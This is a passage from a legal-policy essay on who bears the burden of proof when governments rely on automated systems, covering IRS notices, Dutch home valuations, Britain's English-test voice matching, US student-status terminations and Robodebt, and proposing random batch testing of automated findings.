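| Trial: the penalty | A large enough understatement, and a supervisor's approval unless the penalty was automatic | A reasonable excuse, if the income was real | She pays the penalty |

Her reply to the first letter matters more than anything her lawyer does later. It brings a human examiner into the case, requires a supervisor to approve the penalty if the IRS persists with it, and starts the record of cooperation that sections 6201(d) and 7491(a) both require. If the IRS phones the publisher at this point, the mistake may take ten minutes to fix. If she has moved and the letter goes to her old address, she loses most of these protections without having done anything wrong.

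The Fifth Circuit has noted that the IRS also has to prove any increase in the tax that it seeks after the case reaches court. The presumption covers only the original figure.

### Silence and the "math error" notice

For some mistakes, the IRS can skip the notice of deficiency. It corrects the return, assesses the extra tax at once and writes to the taxpayer. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 998* (2025) explains that this "math error" power now covers over 20 categories, many of which have little to do with arithmetic. One is a claim for a pandemic credit that doesn't match the IRS's record of what it already paid.

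The taxpayer has 60 days to object. She doesn't have to prove anything at that point. If she asks, the IRS must cancel the assessment and start again under the normal procedure, which gives her access to the Tax Court. If she doesn't respond, she generally has to pay and sue for a refund. Objecting takes very little formally, but it can be hard in practice because it depends largely on whether she understands the letter.

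The IRS typically sends several million math error notices a year, according to *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025) by the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent watchdog within the agency. Some listed several possible errors without identifying which applied, and some left out the 60-day deadline to respond. The *Internal Revenue Service Math and Taxpayer Help Act* (2025) requires each notice to describe the specific error and the line of the return, itemise the changes, and print the deadline in bold 14-point type beside the address on the first page. These rules take effect a year after enactment, which BillTrack50 dates to 25 November 2025, so they apply to notices sent after 25 November 2026. The IRS must also test sending a sample of notices by certified mail.

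The Joint Committee estimated that the bill would reduce revenue by $33 million over ten years, or roughly a dollar per notice, which is a low cost for shifting a practical burden. But the Act doesn't require the IRS to identify the source of a disputed figure, and a taxpayer who thinks the government's record is wrong needs to know which record to challenge.

### What the IRS uses AI for

The programs in these cases match forms and apply formulas. The IRS's newer systems mostly seem to choose whom to examine. Reportify's *After Eliminating 25% Of Its Staff, The IRS Is Turning To AI* quotes an October 2025 inspector general's report that the agency had built machine learning into how it selects returns for audit. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, 65 of which were missing from public reports because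 they were too sensitive or were exempt research. The total had been 10 in August 2022, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*.

The IRS is relying on these tools as its staff shrinks. Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the agency cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025 and that headcount has barely recovered. GAO found that the IRS no longer had enough skilled employees to support or develop AI. In September 2026 the tax inspector general found that the agency tracked data-quality checks on high-impact models inconsistently, according to Bracken (2026) in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, adds that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some uses.

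None of this shows that a model decides what anyone owes, but a model's choice of return can lead to a bill without anyone judging the case. This happens when a program asks the taxpayer for proof and she doesn't answer. Courts generally won't examine how or why the IRS chose her, so she can't use the model's faults to overturn the notice. This matters much more when the notice is presumed correct than it would if the IRS had to prove the tax.

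### Dutch home valuations

Dutch municipalities value every home for tax, largely by computer. An owner who objects is disputing a calculation based on other people's sales, and her own records contain nothing about those sales. Dutch law therefore makes the municipality show that its value isn't too high.

In August 2018, following the *AERIUS* ruling on nitrogen permits, the Dutch Supreme Court set a condition for municipalities that rely on automated valuations to prove a property's taxable value. If an owner wants to check the choices, data and assumptions behind the valuation, the municipality must make them open to inspection. A municipality that can't explain how its model weighted a neighbouring house therefore risks failing to prove its figure. The owner would still owe tax, because the court can set a value itself.

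In an income tax case decided the same day, the Dutch Supreme Court (Hoge Raad, 2018) ruled that an inspector must hand over a relevant document even if the taxpayer already has a copy. If the inspector fails to do so, the taxpayer's copy may affect what the court infers from that failure. Disclosure has not made the valuations easy to follow. Five years later, Kastelein (2023), in *Van black box naar glass box*, was still working on how to make them more understandable.

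### When the constitution or human rights law forbids it

The main constitutional limit on the taxpayer's burden in the United States comes from *Speiser v. Randall*, the case about California's oath for veterans. The Supreme Court held that the state could not make veterans prove that they didn't advocate overthrowing the government, because any mistake would penalize lawful speech.

The case doesn't help the illustrator, whose dispute is about money. It would help a charity if a model marked its publications as unlawful advocacy and the tax authority withdrew its exemption until the charity proved otherwise. The burden of proof is unconstitutional because the tax depends on whether someone stayed within a protected freedom, not because the bill is large.

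The European Court of Human Rights examines tax penalties more closely than assessments. In *Janosevic v. Sweden* (2002), it considered surcharges on a taxi operator whose turnover the tax authority had found to be understated. The court treated the surcharges as criminal charges under the Convention, so the presumption of innocence applied. Sweden could nevertheless impose them without proving intent or negligence. The court thought this presumption against the taxpayer was hard to rebut, but accepted it because he could ask for the surcharges to be lifted on grounds such as an excusable mistake, and because the Convention allows presumptions within reasonable limits.

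Sweden lost on a separate point, access to a court, because the authority took nearly three years to reconsider its decisions and enforcement of the debt bankrupted him in the meantime. Under this ruling, a state that automates its penalties can probably keep a presumption of fault, as long as someone with power to cancel the penalty hears the excuse before collection does serious damage.

### Records the taxpayer never had

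The record-keeping rationale assumes that the missing evidence is something the taxpayer should have kept. That was true of the evidence about Portillo's paint, but it is false for the Dutch homeowner. It is only partly true for the illustrator, because her bank statements may show what she received, but the publisher knows why it reported $18,000.

When a tax authority infers a fact, who should bear the burden of proof depends on whether the taxpayer kept the required records. If a café owner unlawfully keeps no till records, the authority has to estimate his takings from purchases and local prices. His own default prevents a better estimate, so he can fairly bear the risk of error in a reasonable one. But suppose he has complete records, and the authority concludes from a model that they are false because similar cafés usually take more. The authority should then have to show that the comparison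 is a good one, because it holds the data, the model and the test results. The same is true when an authority uses a correct record to infer something else, as Robodebt did when it inferred fortnightly income from yearly tax figures.

The authority should then bear the burden of persuasion on the inference, while the taxpayer keeps it for deductions and for transactions she had to record. Section 7491(b) is close to this rule, and would be closer if it also covered income reconstructed mainly, not solely, from other taxpayers' data.

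Revenue officials will object that cash businesses can forge their records, and that a model may be the only way to detect this. That is a good reason to let the model start an audit. The auditor can then use the methods that *Portillo* listed, such as comparing the owner's bank deposits and spending with his declared income. These methods will still miss some evasion, particularly where the cash never reaches a bank. But the need for revenue doesn't justify relying on the model for much more than starting audits, because most people who receive a correct bill don't contest it, and the authority would have to prove its inference only against those who do.

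## Proving the grounds for refusing or revoking a visa

Tax authorities can often argue that a taxpayer should have kept better records, but in immigration cases the burden of proof depends more on whether someone is asking to enter a country or already has permission to be there. Under 8 U.S.C. 1361, anyone who applies for an American visa, or for admission at the border, must prove that she is eligible. Once officials have admitted her, the government must prove by clear and convincing evidence that she is deportable.

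The U.S. Supreme Court set the higher standard for deportation in *Woodby v. INS* (1966). One of the two people facing deportation had entered as the wife of an American soldier, and the other had lived in the country since he was fourteen. Justice Stewart thought the ordinary civil standard was not enough because deportation could do such people so much harm. Congress has since written the clear and convincing standard into the deportation statute.

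### A burden that no court checks

American judges almost never review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. If the refusal burdens a citizen's constitutional rights, a court will ask only whether the officer gave a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, the test from *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024) narrowed this exception further. A consular officer had refused a visa to an American woman's Salvadoran husband because the officer believed he belonged to a criminal gang, which the husband denied. The Supreme Court held that she had no fundamental constitutional right to have her husband admitted, so no court decided whether the officer was correct.

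This makes a refusal nearly final when an applicant fails to meet her burden of proof. If a database wrongly links her to someone else's arrest, the officer can refuse her because she has not proved that she is eligible. She can apply again, but the next officer may see the same entry. A computer error is therefore hardest to correct at the stage where the law already puts the burden on the applicant.

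### How Britain matched voices

In February 2014 the BBC programme Panorama showed organised cheating at two English test centres in Britain. Foreign students often needed an English-language certificate to extend their visas, and some were paying a proxy to take the speaking test for them. The test was the TOEIC, run by the American organisation Educational Testing Service (ETS). At the Home Office's request, ETS searched its recordings for voices that appeared under more than one name.

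The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) describes how ETS looked for cheating. Software compared the recordings from 66,471 tests and flagged 58,464 as possible cheating. Two trained listeners then checked each flagged test independently. They confirmed 33,735 and had at least some doubt about the other 24,729. Finally, ETS reclassified some tests to fit the pattern of results at their test centre.

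ETS classed a result as "invalid" if it thought the evidence of a proxy was clear, and "questionable" if it had weaker grounds for suspicion, such as many invalid results at the same centre. Parallel Parliament (2019) reports that the House of Commons was given figures of 33,725 invalid and 22,694 questionable results for tests taken in Britain. The auditors' figures are slightly lower, at 33,663 and 22,476, and only 2,222 British results raised no suspicion. These figures count tests, and some people took several. According to the High Court's *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office* (2026), the Home Office relied on the invalid results to cancel or refuse permission to stay in over 40,000 cases.

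A matched voice shows that one person probably spoke in two tests. To prove that a particular student cheated, the Home Office also had to show that the recording came from her test and that she knew about the proxy. Voice recognition can't establish either fact, however accurate it is.

### What the experts criticised

ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before, and it ran no pilot or control group. For two years the Home Office revoked visas without asking any expert whether the method worked. An expert for the National Union of Students said in 2015 that the software could have been wrong in up to 20 percent of cases and the human listeners in up to 30 percent. Starting from a 2 percent error rate in a pilot on a different ETS test, the Home Office's expert estimated in 2016 that far fewer than 1 percent of the people accused were innocent. Neither expert knew which software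 ETS had used or how well its listeners performed.

The two estimates are closer than they look. If the software wrongly matched 20 percent of honest recordings, and each of the two listeners independently missed the mistake 30 percent of the time, only 1.8 percent of honest recordings would still be wrongly matched after all three checks. But the listeners' mistakes were probably not independent, since a poor recording or an unfamiliar accent could mislead both.

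Other experts criticised how recordings were linked to candidates. The audio files had lost their original time, date and location stamps, so nobody could use these to check where a recording came from.

The National Audit Office found anomalies that the Home Office had not investigated. In 100 of the speaking tests marked invalid, the supposed proxy had scored too low for study in Britain, although someone paid to take the test would be expected to pass. ETS had also wrongly listed some 6,000 people as British. Its lists suggested that it had marked 462 more tests invalid than its listeners had confirmed, presumably because of patterns at particular centres. The auditors accepted that there had been mass cheating, and these anomalies cast little doubt on that, but they suggest that the case against some individuals was weaker than the word "invalid" implied.

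### Who had to prove what

The first leading case was *SM and Qadir* (2016), which the tribunal decided before ETS began releasing recordings. The tribunal described a burden of proof that moved in three steps. The Home Secretary had to produce enough evidence to raise the issue of dishonesty. The student then had to give an innocent explanation with some minimum plausibility. If she did, the Home Secretary had to prove that it was probably untrue. The tribunal found "multiple frailties" in the government's evidence and thought the evidence passed the first step only narrowly. The two students won because the tribunal believed them.

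The National Audit Office took the ruling to mean that a candidate "must demonstrate their innocence". That misstated the law, though it fairly described most students' position.

In *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal rejected the idea that the burden of proof shifts during a case. Someone who appeals against an immigration decision usually has the burden, but the Home Secretary has it throughout when the issue is dishonesty. Each side gets one chance to present its evidence, and the judges thought that neither could prepare properly if the burden might shift. They set the standard at the ordinary balance of probabilities and held that the seriousness of the accusation did not create a requirement for "cogent" evidence. A student facing removal from Britain is therefore less protected on this point than one facing deportation from the United States.

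The ruling on the burden did not help the two appellants. The tribunal held that the general evidence of fraud, together with an invalid result, was "amply sufficient" to prove cheating unless the student offered a credible reply. It put the "false positive" rate at 1 percent, or possibly 3 percent, and seems to have meant the share of invalid results that were wrong, which would be roughly 340 to 1,000 tests. The judges attributed the lower figure to Philip Harrison, who had given evidence for the students in 2016, but the auditors attribute a very similar estimate to the Home Office's expert.

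The judges relied partly on ETS's reputation when considering whether the recordings belonged to the right candidates. ETS ran 50 million tests a year, and they thought nobody would use it if it mixed up its candidates. This is weak evidence about test centres whose own staff were cheating. EIN's *Upper Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) delivers latest verdict on TOEIC scandal* summarises a BBC investigation in which ETS staff said that managers had blocked attempts to close fraudulent centres because they feared losing fees. But ignoring fraud is different from mislabelling recordings, and no expert had identified a mix-up.

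The tribunal's better argument was that a centre had no obvious reason to replace an honest candidate's answers, since candidates who failed would pay to sit the test again. The judges concluded that a proxy's answers would hardly ever end up under the name of someone who had not taken part in the fraud.

Yet the judges quoted an apparent exception in their own decision. Bernita Basnet, a candidate from Nepal who spoke good English, told a criminal court that a woman sat down beside her at a London centre and insisted on doing her test, despite her protests. The judges used this as evidence of organised cheating, but did not consider what would have happened to Basnet if ETS had matched the woman's voice. Basnet knew about the proxy, so she could have refused to use the certificate, but her experience still shows that a proxy's voice on a recording doesn't prove that the candidate agreed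 to the substitution.

### Hidden rooms

In the Upper Tribunal's *Varkey & Joseph* (2024), the students' lawyers suggested how an honest candidate might not know that a proxy's answers had replaced their own. Some centres had a hidden room where proxies took the test. In one version, candidates in the public room sat a test that seemed normal, but the centre uploaded only the proxies' answers. A candidate could then pay, answer every question and pass without suspecting anything.

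The tribunal accepted that some centres had hidden rooms, and that a centre with one would probably find it easiest to replace everybody's answers. This weakens the argument about motive, because a centre that replaced the whole session's answers needed no reason to pick out an honest candidate. But the judges thought such centres would have turned honest candidates away. They relied on an email from a man who said that a college in east London had not let his nephew take the test himself. They described the evidence that centres secretly ran two tests in parallel as sparse and close to speculation, and said that an appeal "is not determined on what is possible".

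That description seems too dismissive. In January 2014 one of ETS's own auditors had named the same college and three test dates on which he was sure staff had run a test on several control computers and uploaded only one set of answers. His email is direct evidence that the technique existed, though it doesn't show that any of the candidates were honest.

Varkey, a nurse with a degree in English literature, faced stronger evidence against his test centre. All 1,281 of its speaking tests had been classed as invalid or questionable. When the same auditor visited in January 2013, the auditor held a candidate's hand still and saw the typing continue on the screen, which no candidate could have failed to notice. Varkey also said he had taken an earlier speaking test there on a Monday when ETS had none scheduled. In his favour, he had passed the speaking and writing parts of another English test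 only weeks before, failing only in reading. The tribunal still found that he had cheated, and that he did so to be sure of a result before he enrolled on a course.

His lawyers also compared the case with the Post Office scandal. The judges replied that nobody had found a fault in ETS's systems like those in Horizon. That is a real difference, but it can't count for much until someone with full access has examined ETS's systems, because for years the subpostmasters had no proof of a fault either.

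### What an innocent student could reply

Suppose that 99 of every 100 people with an invalid result cheated. An innocent student then needs evidence that is 99 times as likely to come from an honest candidate as from a cheat to make the odds even. If 97 of every 100 cheated, she needs evidence about 32 times as likely. Good English might be twice as likely among honest candidates, which in the first case would reduce the probability that she cheated from 99 percent to about 98.

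| Possible reply | How well it separates honest candidates from cheats | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| The voice on the recording is hers | Very well, since it shows that ETS was wrong about the proxy | She can, by asking ETS |
| She speaks good English | Poorly, because nervous or busy people who speak well may also cheat | She can |
| She travelled to the centre and paid the fee | Poorly, because people who used proxies often did both | She can, if she kept the records |
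| She remembers the session in detail | Fairly well soon after the test, but much less years later | She can |
| The centre replaced everyone's answers without telling them | Well, if she can also show that it accepted honest candidates | ETS, the police or the centre's staff |

The tribunal was right that the recording is a valuable safeguard. But it can't help someone whose answers the centre replaced, because the voice on it will be someone else's. That person needs the evidence in the last row of the table, which they have almost no way of getting.

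Memory is also a poor guide to honesty, because honest people forget details too. The appellant DK said in a 2019 witness statement that ten to twelve people had attended his test in 2013. There had been 27, and the tribunal counted the error against him. The tribunal had stronger reasons to disbelieve RK. Her first score was too low, and the Home Office had received a second certificate in her name with a better score, which she said she knew nothing about.

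*DK and RK* has become a kind of factual precedent. According to the High Court, the Court of Appeal held that another tribunal would need substantial fresh evidence to depart from it. Letting an agency prove its system once is sensible, but the tribunal in 2022 had not heard from the ETS security specialist whose evidence about hidden rooms came before the judges in *Varkey*. A general finding like this should be easy to reopen when the agency or its contractor discloses something new.

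The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), its current guidance for caseworkers, says that a person can still rebut the accusation but needs more than a bare assertion of innocence. It also stops caseworkers from certifying a human rights claim as clearly unfounded because of the test unless a court or tribunal has already found deception. These rules protect the right to answer the accusation, which many students didn't have when it would have helped them most.

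### Winning an appeal and clearing a name

In the early years, the Home Office told people with invalid test results to leave the country immediately. Many could appeal only from abroad until the courts ruled in December 2017 that such appeals gave too little protection. By March 2019, about 7,200 people with suspect results had left voluntarily and the Home Office had forcibly removed about 2,500 more, though not always because of the test.

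People with suspect results won about 40 percent of the first-level appeals that the courts heard. Many won on other grounds, such as family life, so this figure doesn't measure how many accusations were wrong. The National Audit Office reports that, in the first 385 appeals the Home Office lost, judges found the person innocent in 17 percent and found that the Home Office had not proved cheating in 57 percent. The burden of persuasion may therefore have decided about 220 of these cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it rarely matters.

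When three former students sued the Home Office for damages, it accused them of fraud again. Blackstone Chambers reports that in June 2026 the High Court barred it from doing so against two of them, because it had already lost that issue in their appeals. This was the first time a court had made an immigration tribunal's finding binding in this way in a civil claim, according to Garden Court Chambers' *No second bite of the cherry for Home Office*.

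Mosaraf Hossain, the third claimant, had never used his certificate in a visa application, but his university removed him from his course because of the accusation. The day before his appeal hearing in 2019, the Home Office gave him permission to stay, so the tribunal no longer had the power to decide the case. He went to the hearing anyway, hoping to clear his name. According to Solicitors Journal's *High Court strips fraud insinuations from Home Office defences*, he could not show that repeating the accusation was an abuse of process. An agency that gives up just before a hearing can therefore maintain an accusation that the tribunal might have rejected. If an agency withdraws a decision based on alleged dishonesty, it should also have to withdraw the accusation or let the tribunal decide whether it is true.

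### The American student terminations

In spring 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began ending the student status of people whose names appeared in a national crime database. Officials told a federal court that they had run about 1.3 million names through it and found about 6,400 matches. The database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never convicted, so a match doesn't show that the person committed a crime.

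According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Bushireddy v. Lyons* (March 2026), the office that manages student records started only about six terminations in 2024 but made about 5,500 between January and early May 2025. If nearly all of those came from the 6,400 hits, the office acted on roughly six hits in seven.

Mansi Reddy Bushireddy came from India to Texas for a master's degree in computer science. Police arrested her for shoplifting in April 2023, and the charge ended that August after she completed a course and community service. In April 2025 her university told her that ICE had terminated her student record because of either a criminal records check or a revoked visa. She had no warning or chance to reply, and the notice didn't identify the criminal record.

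The arrest was hers, so the match was correct, but it didn't establish a ground for ending her status. The rule ICE relied on covers convictions for violent crimes with a possible sentence of more than a year. She had been charged with a minor, non-violent offence, and the charge was listed as "DISMISSED" in the spreadsheet entry the agency had. Anyone who compared the entry with the rule should have seen that the rule didn't apply. The agency's whole file was a few emails and several pages of a redacted spreadsheet, with no clear sign that an official had considered her case individually.

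Judge Sparkle Sooknanan held that the termination of Bushireddy's record was arbitrary and capricious, and barred ICE from ending the record for any reason outside the statute and regulations. Another judge of the same court had reached the same conclusion in *Patel v. Lyons* three weeks earlier. By the time Sooknanan ruled, ICE had restored all the records, after courts around the country issued emergency orders.

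ICE never had to produce the clear and convincing evidence that *Woodby* requires, because it didn't start deportation proceedings. It changed a database entry, and the government argued in court that this had not altered Bushireddy's legal status. The judge didn't believe that argument, since the government had told students in her position, on its own website, to apply for reinstatement or leave at once. The *Woodby* standard does little to protect a student who leaves the country before any hearing.

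The State Department also revoked thousands of these students' visas, and the judge noted that no court could review those decisions. The students could stay, but any who went home, even for a visit, would need a new visa to return. As applicants under section 1361, they would have to prove that they were eligible. A bad match can therefore shift the burden of proof from the government to the student.

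### When tax figures suggest dishonesty

In *Balajigari v Home Secretary* (2019), England's Court of Appeal dealt with a different kind of mismatch. Some skilled migrants applying to settle had declared much lower earnings to the tax authority than they had reported for the same period in earlier visa applications. The Home Office inferred that they had lied either to it or to the tax authority.

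The court held that such a discrepancy justifies suspicion and calls for an explanation, but does not by itself justify a finding of dishonesty. Before refusing someone for dishonesty, the Home Office must tell her what it suspects and give her a chance to respond. If she has no convincing explanation, the Home Office may infer that she lied, but she never has the legal burden of proving that she didn't.

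This is legally close to *DK and RK*, but the two kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. An accountant's mistake or confusion over accounting periods can easily make two income figures disagree, while a stranger's voice on an applicant's test is much harder to explain innocently. An agency should have to measure how often honest people's figures disagree before it treats silence or a clumsy explanation as proof of a lie.

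### Officers who decide in bulk

Canada's immigration department uses a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, which gathers details from many applications so that officers can work through them quickly, and helps them produce standard reasons for refusal. Canadian courts assume that an officer considered all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise, an assumption related to the presumption of regularity. Rejected applicants have argued that courts should not assume this when officers process files in bulk.

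The argument failed in *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a case about a work permit. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and held that it had to review whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of the software used to prepare it. Applicants do better with an older rule from *Cepeda-Gutierrez v. Canada* (1998). The more important the evidence an officer fails to mention, the more readily a court will infer that the officer overlooked it. If a student sends bank statements covering her fees and the officer refuses her application, writing only that she lacks funds, she can win without knowing anything about Chinook.

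That approach is fair when the reasons are specific, but it works less well when a tool supplies a stock sentence that would fit almost any file. The department could settle the question by recording which documents the officer opened and for how long. If it keeps no such record, a court has little basis for assuming that she read a document she never mentions in her reasons.

### Faces scanned in the street

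ICE officers also use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a person's face with government photographs. In October 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told the news site 404 Media that ICE officials had said they considered a match "definitive" proof of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said an officer could disregard a birth certificate showing that the person was American. This is a political opponent's report of a briefing, but if it is accurate, ICE is applying a conclusive presumption that no statute authorises.

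In deportation proceedings the government must first prove that the person is a foreigner. A face recognition match is some evidence of who she is, but it can't show that the immigration record linked to the photograph is right or up to date. False matches also increase with the number of photographs searched. If the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, a search of 10 million photographs will turn up about ten wrong people. Tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have found that the best programs are very accurate with good photographs and considerably worse with poor ones. An agency that relies on a face recognition app should therefore know how often the app fails on pictures its own officers take outdoors.

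A match may justify asking for a name or a document. It should not outweigh a birth certificate or passport unless the officer has a specific reason to think the document is false or belongs to someone else.

### Entry, loss of status and accusations of lying

The divided burden that suits benefit applications would also suit visa applications. A student would have to prove her place on a course, her funds and her English, while an agency that relied on a database match would have to prove that the record was hers and met the legal ground for refusal. Where courts won't review the decision, an official outside the visa section should do so, using evidence other than the match. Governments will object that some security records must stay secret. The reviewer can examine them without showing them to the applicant, though she will then have much less chance to correct a mistake.

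A government that wants to end someone's permission to stay should have to prove its grounds by clear and convincing evidence. The same rule should apply to any database change that would force a person to stop working or leave the country. Except in an emergency, the government should not make such a change until the person has seen the record and had a chance to respond.

The government should bear the burden of proof when it accuses someone of lying, even if that person is applying for a visa. A finding of deception can harm an applicant for years, and under the Home Office's guidance it counts against her good character if she later applies for citizenship. That is a reason to require clear and convincing proof here too, both that what she submitted was false and that she knew it. Most of the people who cheated in the English-test cases would probably still have lost under that standard,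 since a stranger's voice on a recording from a test centre with no genuine results is strong evidence of cheating.

If the evidence leaves real doubt, the government can still refuse to accept the certificate and ask her to take another test. It offered a new test to 1,400 people with questionable results who were waiting for visa extensions, and about 350 accepted. A new test shows whether she speaks English, which was the purpose of the visa rule, though it can't show whether she cheated the first time.

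## Correcting errors for people who never appeal

A burden of proof protects people who contest a finding, but a systematic error also harms people who don't. A student who persuades a tribunal that she took her own English test clears only her own name. If the agency has to prove the café worker's $2,300 debt and can't, she pays nothing, but another woman whose debt came from the same averaging pays in full because she believed the letter.

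### Losing cases without changing the program

Carney calculates that about one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached a tribunal, roughly 400 of the 794,000 debts. He describes this as the first such calculation anywhere. The calculation was hard because the department had never labelled the debts that came from averaging, so officials had to search the files by hand for suspiciously steady fortnightly earnings. Nobody knows how many people asked for an internal review and then gave up.

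The department also made it harder to reach a tribunal. People had to go through internal review first, and officials often refused or delayed the formal decision they needed before they could appeal.

Tribunal members ruled against the scheme about 210 times, and the department never appealed. The first-level hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish its reasons, while an appeal would have produced a public ruling that threatened the whole scheme. Carney says the Royal Commission found that officials chose not to appeal for this reason. A stricter burden of proof would have changed little, since the department was already losing these cases without putting the scheme at risk.

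Australia has since closed part of this gap. The new tribunal can publish anonymised reasons, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers, agencies or the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. An agency then has three months to say what it has done. At Robodebt's pace of 20,000 debts a week, a program could raise another 260,000 in that time. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned how the department allocated wages to benefit fortnights. The department had suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly. But the Council declined to hold an inquiry, and a referral can't compel an agency to correct anyone's case.

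### Why reversal rates mislead

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 adverse findings, 200 people appeal, and 100 of them win before a tribunal that is always right. The reversal rate is 50 percent. The agency made at least 100 mistakes, but it could have made as many as 9,900, because nobody has checked the 9,800 findings that people didn't appeal. Its error rate could therefore be from 1 to 99 percent.

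Real figures are almost as hard to interpret. The reversal rates in *Mathews*, 58.6 percent on appeal and 3.3 percent overall, would be consistent if only about 6 percent of people had appealed. The 40 percent success rate in the English-test appeals includes many that people won on unrelated grounds. In Robodebt, tribunals ruled against the scheme in about half the cases that reached them, if Carney's two figures are comparable, although the same legal fault affected every debt based on averaging alone. Michigan's 93 percent is better evidence about a whole system because it came from a file review that did not depend on who had appealed.

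A reversal rate also depends on how well the reviewers do their job. *Reviewing Administrative Review*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, examines nearly four million decisions on American disability benefits from 2010 to 2014. The outcome of a claim depended more on which judge heard it than on how strong it was. On average, the body that hears appeals did not distinguish between harsh and generous judges, although correcting for their differences would have meant overturning harsh judges more often. The article suggests selecting cases for review at random where people rarely appeal against even the most extreme judges.

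### Testing a whole batch

A legislature could apply that idea to automated findings and attach a legal consequence to the result. The rule would work as follows.

1. The law defines a batch in advance as all adverse findings that one version of a program makes on one legal ground during a set period. The batch includes findings that people have paid or never answered.
2. A body outside the agency, such as the national auditor, draws a random sample from the whole batch.
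3. Trained staff decide each sampled case again from payslips, bank statements and other source records, without seeing the program's answer. They mark a finding as wrong if the person owed nothing or materially less.
4. The outside body estimates the error rate for the batch and how far chance could have distorted the estimate.
5. If the rate is clearly above a limit set by law, the agency loses any presumption in its favour for every finding in the batch. It must stop collecting until it has proved each debt individually, and must either prove the debts people have already paid or refund them.
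6. The agency can regain the presumption for new findings by repairing the program and passing another test.

Suppose a batch contains 40,000 debts, the error limit is 5 percent, and staff find 30 errors in a sample of 200. The estimated error rate is 15 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 11 to 21 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples. Even the bottom of this interval is more than twice the limit, so the batch fails. It probably contains about 6,000 wrong debts, and almost certainly more than 4,000. If each new decision costs $500 (an invented figure), the test costs $100,000, or $2.50 for each debt in the batch.

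In a sample of 200, the whole interval is above 5 percent if there are at least 17 errors and below it if there are three or fewer. Four to 16 errors would be inconclusive, so the law has to specify who loses in that case, which is the burden of persuasion again, applied to the batch. A reasonable rule would let the agency keep the presumption for a few months while it pays for a larger sample, and take it away if the agency still can't show that the error rate is below the limit.

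The sampling test also needs a rule for findings that can't be checked because no records survive. If 20 of 200 sampled findings are wrong and another 40 can't be checked, the sample's error rate is between 10 and 30 percent. The batch fails even if all 40 were correct.

The rule proposed here requires the agency to make the individual decisions it avoided when it relied on the program. It doesn't cancel any debt based on a sample, which answers an objection agencies may raise, that a sample can't decide anyone's case. They could base that objection on *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the U.S. Supreme Court disapproved of what it called "Trial by Formula" and held that an employer accused of discrimination was entitled to individual decisions before it owed back pay.

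The rule needs adapting for tax and visas. Where a taxpayer bears the burden of persuasion, removing the presumption of correctness won't help someone with no records, so the law would also have to shift that burden to the tax authority for the batch. Where officials have refused visas or benefits, there is no collection to stop, so they should have to reopen the refusals without waiting for new applications.

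Some legal scholars think the Constitution should require more of this kind of work. In *The New Due Process*, a forthcoming article mainly about American civil courts, Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer (2027) argue that due process must cover how an institution ensures accurate decisions at scale, as well as what each litigant may do at a hearing. They draw on Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law who emphasised the design, oversight and continuous improvement of decision-making systems. Courts have not generally accepted this view, although the Idaho judge who ordered regular testing of the budget tool came close. A legislature therefore shouldn't wait for the courts to require this work.

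### A quality check that didn't work

Random checking can still fail if the agency controls it. The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals over American veterans' benefits. Between 2003 and 2016, it sent a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions to a team of staff lawyers (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*). When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision.

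Because the Board chose drafts for review at random, the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in everything but the review. Ho and colleagues could therefore measure its effect fairly, even though only some veterans appeal. Using records of nearly 600,000 cases, they found that review had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. They attribute this to the Board's performance target for "accuracy", which worked against correcting errors. An office that publishes an accuracy score has a reason to define errors narrowly, because every error it records lowers the score.

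In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the program mainly to reassure Congress and other overseers. Ames had run the review office, so this is partly an insider's criticism, but the random selection makes the main result hard to dispute. They recommend combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected, and better management within the agency.

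The Board's experience is a good reason to have an outside body draw the sample and define what counts as an error. It also shows the value of holding the agency responsible for the whole batch. The Board's lawyers could correct only the drafts they read, so even a perfect review would have left at least 90 percent of its decisions unchanged.

### Proving a claim to a refund

After officials accept that a batch of decisions was wrong, they still have to work out what each person should get back, and this can again require people to prove things they can't.

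Robodebt's refunds mostly avoided the problem because they depended on how the department had calculated the debt and what it had collected. The department could establish both from its own files, so nobody needed to find an old payslip. The Australian government agreed to withdraw about $1.763 billion in debts and refund the $751 million it had collected from 381,000 people. It had repaid $707.9 million by the time it settled the first class action, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

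In the 2021 settlement, the government paid a further $112 million, including legal costs, largely to compensate people for the time it had held their money. About 394,000 people shared the payment, receiving less than $300 each on average. The court declared that a debt was invalid if it rested solely on averaging and the department had no other evidence that the person's earnings were steady. The government promised not to claim such debts again from the people it had already pursued, though it could still claim a debt it had calculated from real records.

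About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the action received nothing. The department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements or other information they had sent in. The judge thought their claims would probably fail because the figures were accurate. That is a fair reason not to refund money they owed, but they had done the department's work for it, and the settlement ended their right to sue. Only the 680 people who had filed objections could opt out at that stage.

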